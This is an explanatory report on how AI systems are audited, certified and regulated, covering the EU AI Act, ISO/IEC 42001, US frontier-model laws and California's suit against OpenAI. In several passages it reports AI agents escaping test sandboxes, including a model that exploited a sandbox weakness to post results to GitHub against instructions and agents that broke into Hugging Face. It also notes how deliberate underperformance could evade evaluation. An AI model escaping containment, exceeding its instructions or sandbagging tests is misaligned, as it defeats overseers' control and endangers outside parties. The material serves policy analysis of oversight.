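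Training will help with honest mistakes, but it won't change who chooses or pays the auditor. Andersen's accountants had professional licences, and Gujarat already required its auditors to have degrees and recertify regularly. A professional body could counter the pressure to be lenient if it expelled members for dishonest work. A voluntary code can't do that, and even a compulsory one would work only if somebody discovered the dishonesty.

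### Private verifiers or public inspectors

The arrangements differ in who chooses the auditor, who pays and whether anyone rechecks the work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
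| US public companies since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | The oversight board, for a sample of audits |
| New York hiring tools | Usually the employer | Usually the employer or the tool's vendor | A city department, which missed most potential problems |
| California's verifiers | The developer | The developer | Nobody has a duty to |

Supporters argue that private verifiers can hire scarce experts and change their methods faster than a government agency can. Senator McNerney's office presents California's scheme as a flexible, voluntary framework. Verifiers could also try different methods, which is useful when nobody knows the best way to test for a danger. The same organisation can work in several countries, so a developer wouldn't have to open its systems to a new team for every government.

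Competition between verifiers is also the main argument against them. If developers choose freely, verifiers may compete by being cheap and undemanding, and customers will struggle to notice. A public body could limit this by setting the standards. According to the California State Assembly, an intermediate version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for AI audits, including some stricter than the law requires. The final law has no such commission.

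A public inspectorate doesn't need developers as customers, and lawmakers can give it the power to demand documents and arrive unannounced. French inspectors exposed the fraud at PIP, which its private certifier had missed through years of visits. But public inspectors can fail too. Gujarat introduced private audits because its government inspections didn't seem to be working, and New York's department made poor use of its powers. Governments may also want their own AI industry to succeed, and a developer's political allies could cut an inspectorate's budget.

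The Gujarat experiment combined private auditors with a regulator that could punish factories, and stopped factories from controlling who audited them. For AI, a public body could choose private experts based on the danger being assessed, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat part of their work. California's verifiers could fit into such a system, but only if developers no longer chose or paid them.

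## Standards, conformity assessment and certificates

The European Union already relies on private bodies to check some products, including lifts and toys, against public requirements. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system under this arrangement. The AI Act extends it to high-risk AI systems.

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks one or more of three European standards organisations to write a standard, and their expert committees draft it. If the Commission finds that the standard matches the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows this "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements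 the standard covers.

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard could explain how to measure it. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to convince the authorities that the method is good enough.

### A hiring tool under the AI Act

The EU AI Act counts software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because employment is one of eight sensitive areas it lists. Under draft guidelines from the Commission, human involvement doesn't change this, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The software therefore stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision, whereas New York City's hiring law might not cover it in that case.

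The vendor has to meet these requirements:

| Requirement | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | List foreseeable harms, such as rejecting qualified people because of their age; reduce them; test the tool against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand |
| Data | Use applications that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible; look for bias |
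| Documentation and records | Describe how the tool works and how the vendor tested it; make the tool log its own operation |
| Instructions | Tell employers what the tool is for, how accurate it is and when it may fail |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that recruiters can interpret its rankings, avoid relying on them too much and overrule them |
| Accuracy and security | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it |
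| Quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports, and make named people responsible |

These requirements depend on one another. Suppose the vendor tests the tool on 2,000 qualified applicants and it wrongly rejects 100 of them (5%). If 100 of the 2,000 are over 60 and the tool rejects 20 of those, its error rate is 20% for that group and about 4% for everyone else. The vendor will notice the difference only if its test data includes enough older applicants and its risk assessment has led someone to compare age groups.

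The vendor carries out the conformity assessment before selling the tool. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its legal requirements) and registers the tool in an EU database.

The CE mark on an employer's AI tool is based on the vendor's own declaration, though the employer might assume that an official has examined the tool. The main deterrent against a false declaration is the chance that a regulator will later investigate and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

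### When an outsider must do the assessment

Notified bodies are outside assessors that national governments designate to carry out conformity assessments. Whether a company needs one depends on the system:

- For hiring, credit scoring, education and the other listed uses apart from biometrics, the provider assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
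- For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often requires a notified body.

Even in the last group, an outside assessment isn't always required, because some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, preserves that option.

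Companies can easily misunderstand these rules, which don't require a third-party assessment for hiring tools or most other listed uses. In *AI Governance and Assurance*, slides for a March 2026 webinar, Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati (2026) wrote that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system would need one. They work for BSI, a British certifier that sells AI testing and certification.

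The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment partly by the limited experience of existing certifiers, who know product safety better than risks such as discrimination. That is a fair reason not to give them the job immediately, but it means a hiring tool can go on sale and be used to reject applicants without an independent check first.

The EU is trying to increase the number of assessors. Under the Omnibus, notified bodies for products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin, so the bodies will need a separate designation under the AI Act by then. Each designation will specify which products and AI technologies the body is competent to assess, which should prevent it from approving systems outside its expertise.

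### Late standards and postponed duties

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations, to develop AI standards. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to catch up. A draft could skip the final vote if the earlier consultation was positive. The committee would then deal with comments from the consultation in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from Europe's trade union confederation, reports that small groups of experts already active in the work were to finish drafts.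 These measures save time but give critics less chance to change a standard before companies start using it.

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The other standards were still in development in late October. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, so a hiring-tool vendor that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the requirements for quality management, but not those for data, human oversight or accuracy.

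The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The stated reasons were that standards and guidance were late and that governments hadn't set up national authorities in time. According to the Omnibus, keeping the original dates would have meant much higher costs for companies, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the rules differently. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes her and also cites media reports that large technology firms had lobbied for easier rules.

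One objection to the delay is that companies can comply without harmonised standards. Vendors can already document their tools, test them for bias and let recruiters overrule them. The delay spares companies some uncertainty, but tools may treat applicants unfairly in the meantime. Lawmakers could have postponed only the duties that depend most on technical standards and started simpler ones, such as registration, on time.

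The original Act already exempted systems that were on the market before the duties began, and the delay gives vendors more time to qualify. A vendor that sells its first copy shortly before the duties begin can generally keep selling the same design to private employers without complying. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Many products will probably lose it eventually, since AI software changes often, but the rule also gives vendors a reason to postpone improvements or describe them as minor.

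Companies whose employees help write the standards may also benefit if the work runs late. This gives them an incentive to delay it, even if every expert on the committee acts in good faith.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get an independent certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023. As a management-system standard, it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work, not for what the organisation produces.

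The company first assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people. It then introduces controls, audits itself and corrects what isn't working. The standard's annex contains 38 controls, according to BSI's slides, covering areas such as data, suppliers and the development of AI systems. The company doesn't have to adopt them all. It writes a Statement of Applicability explaining why it includes or excludes each control, according to *What is AI assurance?* (Win, Sears and McQuillen, 2026), an article from an Australian law firm that advises on the standard.

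An auditor of the hiring-tool vendor would check that the vendor has a procedure for judging the quality of its data, that someone is responsible for the procedure, and that staff follow it. The auditor could confirm all of this without measuring how many qualified older applicants the tool rejects.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a certifier found the company's system for managing AI to meet the standard, within a stated scope that might cover only part of the company. It doesn't mean that a particular model is safe, accurate or fair, or that the company has chosen a sensible level of risk. It also doesn't create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard.

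Some certificate holders claim more than this. In testimonials on BSI's slides, a manager at Tonic Easy Medical says certification means physicians can trust its system's guidance to be reliable and accurate. The head of Umony says certification lets him tell banks that it's safe for his system to review their data. A well-managed company may be more likely to build a reliable and safe system, but the certificate doesn't show that it has.

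BSI sells model testing as a separate service and describes it as complementary to ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Customers send BSI their models, data and reported scores, and BSI checks properties such as bias and robustness. This comes much closer than certification to assuring a product, but the customer supplies the data. The customer may also submit a file of the model's predictions instead of the model, and BSI then has to trust that the product made them. The slides list tasks such as classifying images and identifying people, but not open-ended conversation, which is much harder to score.

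A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including the competence of their auditors. It can make certificates from different firms more comparable, but the audits still assess management and don't test models.

The best-known American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance with four functions:

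- Govern: assign responsibility and set policies.
- Map: work out how people will use a system and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

NIST doesn't certify companies against its AI Risk Management Framework, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A company's claim to follow the framework is therefore a first-party claim unless someone else has checked it.

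### Standards without thresholds

Critics of all these standards argue that a committee can't settle technical questions that researchers haven't solved. They expect committees to write rules about procedures instead, and certifiers to end up approving paperwork. The EU's draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives them some support. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

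Suppose one hiring-tool vendor requires its tool to select women at least 90% as often as men, and another accepts 70%. Both might meet the draft standard if they justified their choices with evidence and followed the required steps. The presumption of conformity would then cover both tools, even though they treat women quite differently.

The problem is worse when nobody knows how to measure the danger. A committee could require developers to test whether a model hides its abilities, but it can't specify a reliable test until researchers invent one. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models and points their developers to the EU's Code of Practice, which creates no presumption of conformity.

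Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, also complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of the standards. It wants the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings made public. The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus, and that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal conditions. Seven Commission representatives observe the committee, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can also refuse to publish a reference to a standard that fails to reflect the law.

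That power is a safeguard against a standard that omits a legal requirement, but it works less well against a lenient one. If the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, officials will find it hard to prove that the level the committee set is too low.

Defenders of standards say these documents make vague legal duties workable. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and help turn regulation into "usable engineering practice". The consumer organisation ANEC helped write EN 18286 and supports it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a way to turn legal requirements into verifiable processes, with stronger safeguards for consumers.

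The draft on risk management requires providers to plan tests, check that their safeguards work and evaluate the remaining risk, taking the current state of the art into account. A single limit for every AI system would make little sense, since an error that is trivial in one product could be deadly in another. A committee that set a number too early might also lock in a poor measure.

This defence is fairly convincing for hiring tools. Vendors can count wrongful rejections, and a standard can require them to do so for each group and to set their limit before they see the results. The defence is weaker if only the vendor knows the limit. Regulators can demand the technical documentation, but applicants have no general right to see it. If each vendor's criteria were published, outsiders could challenge weak ones, and the committee would not have to agree on a number. For dangers that nobody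 can measure reliably, a standard can still require a company to admit the uncertainty, but complying with the standard gives little assurance that the model is safe.

It is too early to tell whether the EU's conformity assessments make high-risk AI safer, because the duties don't apply yet. ISO/IEC 42001 is already in use, but its promoters offer little evidence about outcomes. BSI's slides rely on testimonials from certified clients. Win and colleagues assert that the standard creates confidence in AI's performance and safety, but they give no data on whether certified organisations cause less harm.

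A study of whether certification makes AI systems safer should measure the same systems before and after certification, using tests that neither the company nor its certifier chose, and compare them with similar systems at companies still waiting for an audit. Comparing the number of incidents at certified and uncertified companies would be less informative, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. If a certified hiring-tool vendor's error rate for older applicants fell by no more than its uncertified competitors' did, that would suggest certification hadn't made the product fairer, even if it had improved the vendor's records.

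## Laws and commitments for developers of the most capable models

The EU AI Act already imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, whatever other companies later build with those models. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for hiring tools and other high-risk products. In the United States, California's law for frontier developers, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, but six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026.

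The laws identify the most capable models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the three states, so the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have duties only under the EU's law.

| Regime | Who is covered | What they must publish | What they must show an authority | Outside checking | Maximum penalty | Start |
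|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | A summary of the training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed | Notice of each covered model; under the Code, the full framework and a report on each model | Under the Code, outside evaluators, with two exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
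| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | A framework; a report on each new model | Summaries of the risks from internal use; safety incidents | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | A framework; a report on each new model | Identifying details; safety incidents | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
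| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | A framework; a report on each new model; a redacted audit report | Identifying details; safety incidents; the redacted audit report | A yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Nothing | Nothing | An independent auditor or evaluator, not defined further | None | Signed September 2026 |

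For a large company, the maximum fine is much higher in the EU than in California. The EU could fine a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million, while California could fine it up to $1 million for one violation.

The revenue threshold also leaves a gap in the state laws, because a start-up could train an extremely capable model with its investors' money and earn nothing from it. In Illinois, the start-up would have to report serious incidents and publish a report when it released the model, but it wouldn't need a framework or an audit.

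### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this, but the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice does. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must convince the Commission in some other way.

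A signatory first writes a framework that sets out its criteria for acceptable risk, what would trigger extra tests between full assessments, when it expects its models to reach the next risk tier, and who is responsible for managing the risks. The framework must address at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation.

The signatory then writes a report on each model and normally gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, by the time the model goes on the EU market. Like a short safety case, the report explains why the signatory considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It also includes test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official could tell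 from five examples that the questions were too easy, but would learn almost nothing about rare failures.

The developer can release the model without the AI Office's approval as soon as it submits the report. An official who finds a serious flaw in the argument will therefore probably find it after people have started using the model.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model at least as safe as an earlier one that the company has assessed properly. The company must show that the new model creates no materially different routes to harm, scores no higher on simple capability tests and has no known differences that would raise the risk. This exception is reasonable for a smaller version of an existing model. A new flagship model should rarely qualify, because developers build it to be more capable. However, the exception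 relies on the company's own tests, and a model that deliberately underperformed on them could appear to qualify.

The second exception applies if the company searched early, for example through a public call, and still couldn't find qualified evaluators. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test frontier models, so companies could use this exception in good faith, but it also weakens their incentive to help new evaluators get started.

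Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it hasn't promised to use outside evaluators as the Code requires.

For the first year, the AI Office could only encourage companies to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, impose fines, and order companies to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. It doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these powers in the first four months. This is weak evidence of how strict it will be, since it can request information privately and a fine would normally follow a long investigation.

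### From disclosure to verification

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. Breaking the framework is therefore a legal violation, whereas without such a law the company would mainly risk embarrassment. The company still writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes a justification.

California has no routine way to find out whether a company is following its framework. The state might learn of a violation from an employee, since the law protects whistleblowers, or from an incident that the company has to report. But a company that skipped a test and had no incident to report could easily escape notice.

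Illinois tries to solve this by requiring a yearly audit. According to Mondaq, the auditor examines whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act, which include following its own framework, and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

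An audit of this kind tests whether a company did what it said it would, not whether its models are safe. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 100 hacking tasks. The first developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes 80 tasks, and the second's requires them at 20. The first developer releases a model that completes 70 tasks, with no extra safeguards, and keeps perfect records. The second releases a model that completes 25, with strong safeguards, but a manager signs the approval two days late. The auditor would find a deviation only at the second company, even though its model is probably safer.

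A developer that expects an audit has a reason to promise less. It could replace "we will halt training" with "we will consider appropriate measures", because an auditor would struggle to show that it broke the second promise. The Illinois law limits this by requiring the framework to address certain topics, such as capability thresholds and the security of unreleased models, but it doesn't set the thresholds.

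A compliance audit would still have been useful in August 2026, when it was unclear whether OpenAI's framework required a halt to Astra's development. An auditor would have had to decide whether it did and explain the decision in a report. Outsiders currently have to work this out from OpenAI's own announcements.

The developer hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The state receives the same redacted report as the public, so officials may not be able to tell whether the redactions hide something important. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which should at least preserve evidence for a later investigation.

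### The White House Accord

The Accord is a one-page document signed by President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have frontier safety frameworks, aren't among the signatories. The National Law Review describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they could break into computer systems in unintended ways.
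2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Banks and other regulated businesses use similar arrangements. The fourth layer could matter most when a test result threatens a valuable release, because it takes the problem to directors who don't run the project. But the Accord doesn't specify what the committee must do if managers disagree with the auditor, or at what level of danger a company should stop.

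The Accord also leaves out who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, how the auditor should test the controls and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company could therefore hire a friendly consultant for a week, keep the report secret and say it had honoured the Accord. OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors are much more substantial than that, but the Accord gives outsiders no standard for judging whether they are sufficient.

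Even a good auditor could miss a danger if they check only whether a company's controls work "as intended". A monitor built to stop the company's AI agents from deleting files, for example, might do that perfectly but fail to detect an agent copying passwords. Someone also has to assess whether the company chose the right controls.

No law requires companies to follow the Accord and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord suggests that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

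### A federal bill with two kinds of check

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, separates whether a company follows its framework from whether the framework is good enough.

The first check in the U.S. House of Representatives version is a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It applies to frontier model developers that have earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the staff, records and systems the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read the material on site and take no copies.

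The second check applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new official in the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

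The verifier reports at least every six months and sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that response is enough. If the verifier concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within a week.

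The bill gives verifiers some reason to be strict. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer did not carry out. The government can also order another assessment to check the findings. But the developer still chooses its verifier, and the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

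The bill is less clear about what happens when the verifier finds a company's safeguards inadequate and the company disagrees. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill lists no penalty for responding with an inadequate plan. Later regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. The government's strongest power is to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could do this only if the model presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

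If the developer challenges an order at a hearing, the Secretary has to justify it. This protects companies from arbitrary shutdowns, but it puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case puts it on the developer. A model with inadequate safeguards could stay in use while the company and its verifier argued, unless its danger was demonstrably imminent.

The most disputed part of the bill concerns state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for independent audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The July summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also complained that whistleblowers have no way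 to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a serious safety incident confidentially, but that rule might not cover an employee who knew only that the company had skipped a required test.

Trahan has since changed course, and on 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would create a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The full text still wasn't out on 29 November. It may be hard to decide which law is more protective, because Illinois's law covers any frontier developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue, however little it spends on AI, but the federal bill has much higher fines.

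The original bill went to two House committees in July. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models. The firm adds that bipartisan interest may not be enough, because different parties will control the presidency and Congress.

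### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. This is the first big court case over how a developer tests a frontier model, and it doesn't seem to depend on any of the new laws.

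Bonta's main allegations are that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a test environment that OpenAI's models could exploit. The office also says that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about other incidents.

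OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. The reports and safeguards are relevant to whether a court needs to order further changes, but they don't address the allegation about what OpenAI knew in July. If every developer knew that models could behave this way, the attack may have been easier to foresee.

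SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened, but neither news report mentions it, though the complaint may. California's unfair-competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, so if the state had evidence of a breach of SB 53, it could use that to support its case.

The state has good reasons to prefer older laws. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while a nuisance claim can lead to a court order about how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own framework, but doesn't directly require secure test environments. If OpenAI's framework said little about isolating agents during tests, the company could have followed it and still had the accident. To prove a nuisance, the state can argue that the company's conduct was unreasonable, whatever the framework said.

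That flexibility makes the law less predictable than the new statutes. A judge will have to decide what counts as reasonable care in testing a frontier model, with few precedents and no settled technical standard, and OpenAI couldn't have looked up the answer beforehand. The new statutes may also help cases like this one indirectly, because a company that has to publish its safety practices gives the state specific statements to compare with what it did.

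### How far the law should go

Supporters of disclosure laws want companies to explain their safeguards publicly, without the government deciding which safeguards are right. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. He describes states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The White House opposed even this bill, calling it "unfixable" in a letter to Utah's Senate. The bill then failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

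Disclosure is a good first step because it is cheap and easy to introduce, but it works only if somebody can tell whether the disclosures are true. Bonta's complaint that the extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown suggests that California's law hasn't yet given the state that ability.

Supporters of compulsory audits think independent experts can fill this gap. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that models' capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, and welcomes the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. The National Law Review adds that requiring developers to have effective controls and get them tested may stay useful for longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. Both arguments are stronger for audits that judge the safeguards themselves than for audits of compliance.

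Licensing would require a company to get official permission before training or releasing a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency for the most capable models in US Senate testimony in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing plan later that year. OpenAI recently proposed that companies prove they have sufficient safeguards before exceeding a capability limit. This would have much the same effect as licensing if a public authority decided whether the proof was good enough.

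The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, so a report published at release would have come too late. This is a strong reason to check models before or during training. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, also might not have applied to the attack, because it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

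Opponents of licensing reply that nobody can yet reliably tell safe models from dangerous ones, so officials might approve nearly everything or delay harmless models for months. Licensing could also protect established companies from new competitors, and some critics suspected that Altman proposed it for this reason. These objections seem weaker if only a handful of the largest training runs need a licence, because the possible harm is greatest there and a delay of a few weeks would add relatively little to the cost.

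The technology industry mostly argues for light, uniform rules rather than none. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, told the panel Keith reported on that companies need a consistent national approach and that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. The few state laws that apply only to frontier developers don't raise this problem, because small businesses don't train models with 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumes rather than demonstrates. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence against the few aimed at frontier developers.

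Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, which is the main reason to doubt that leaving safety to developers is enough. A rule that applied to all developers would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among companies within the same jurisdiction. The better argument for leaving safety to developers is that they understand their models best and can change their safeguards faster than a legislature can change a law.

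## Monitoring and incident reporting after approval

Developers, auditors and regulators approve models using evidence that starts to go out of date immediately. Developers update the models and connect them to new tools, customers find uses that nobody tested, and attackers share ways to get past the filters.

Evidence that a safeguard works can become outdated even if the safeguard doesn't change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub. The sandbox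 had contained earlier models partly because they gave up, so their record was poor evidence that it would contain a more persistent model.

OpenAI paused access to the model after seeing failures that its tests hadn't covered. It turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

### Deciding in advance when a finding lapses

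Like the cyber safety case described earlier, a finding can lapse on a fixed date or after a specified event, such as the theft of the model. The EU's Code of Practice uses both methods by normally requiring signatories to update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to think their argument for the model's safety no longer holds.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, uses "safety performance indicators" to help reveal problems in a vehicle's safety case, the argument that it is safe. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case, with a threshold. Crossing the threshold casts doubt on the claim, even if no accident has happened. For example, if a safety case claims that a car nearly always leaves cyclists 1.5 metres of room, the company counts how often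 the car passes closer than that.

A developer could do the same for the claim that fewer than one in 10,000 requests for attack code succeed. Suppose its staff check a random sample of 20,000 such requests each month. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, they will find an average of two successes a month, and six or more in fewer than 2% of months, so six is a reasonable threshold. If the rate rises tenfold, they will almost certainly reach that threshold in the first month. If it only triples, they will reach it in about 55% of months, so the claim could be false for a while before anyone knew.

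Some claims need no statistics. If a safety case relies on AI agents having no internet access during tests, a single connection disproves it.

### What OpenAI believed before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI relied on a claim of this kind in the summer of 2026, when it was testing how well several models could break into software. It had switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking to measure the models' full ability. Containment therefore depended on the sandbox, which the company had "tested and validated", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped the sandbox broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

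At least four of OpenAI's working assumptions were wrong:

| What OpenAI assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
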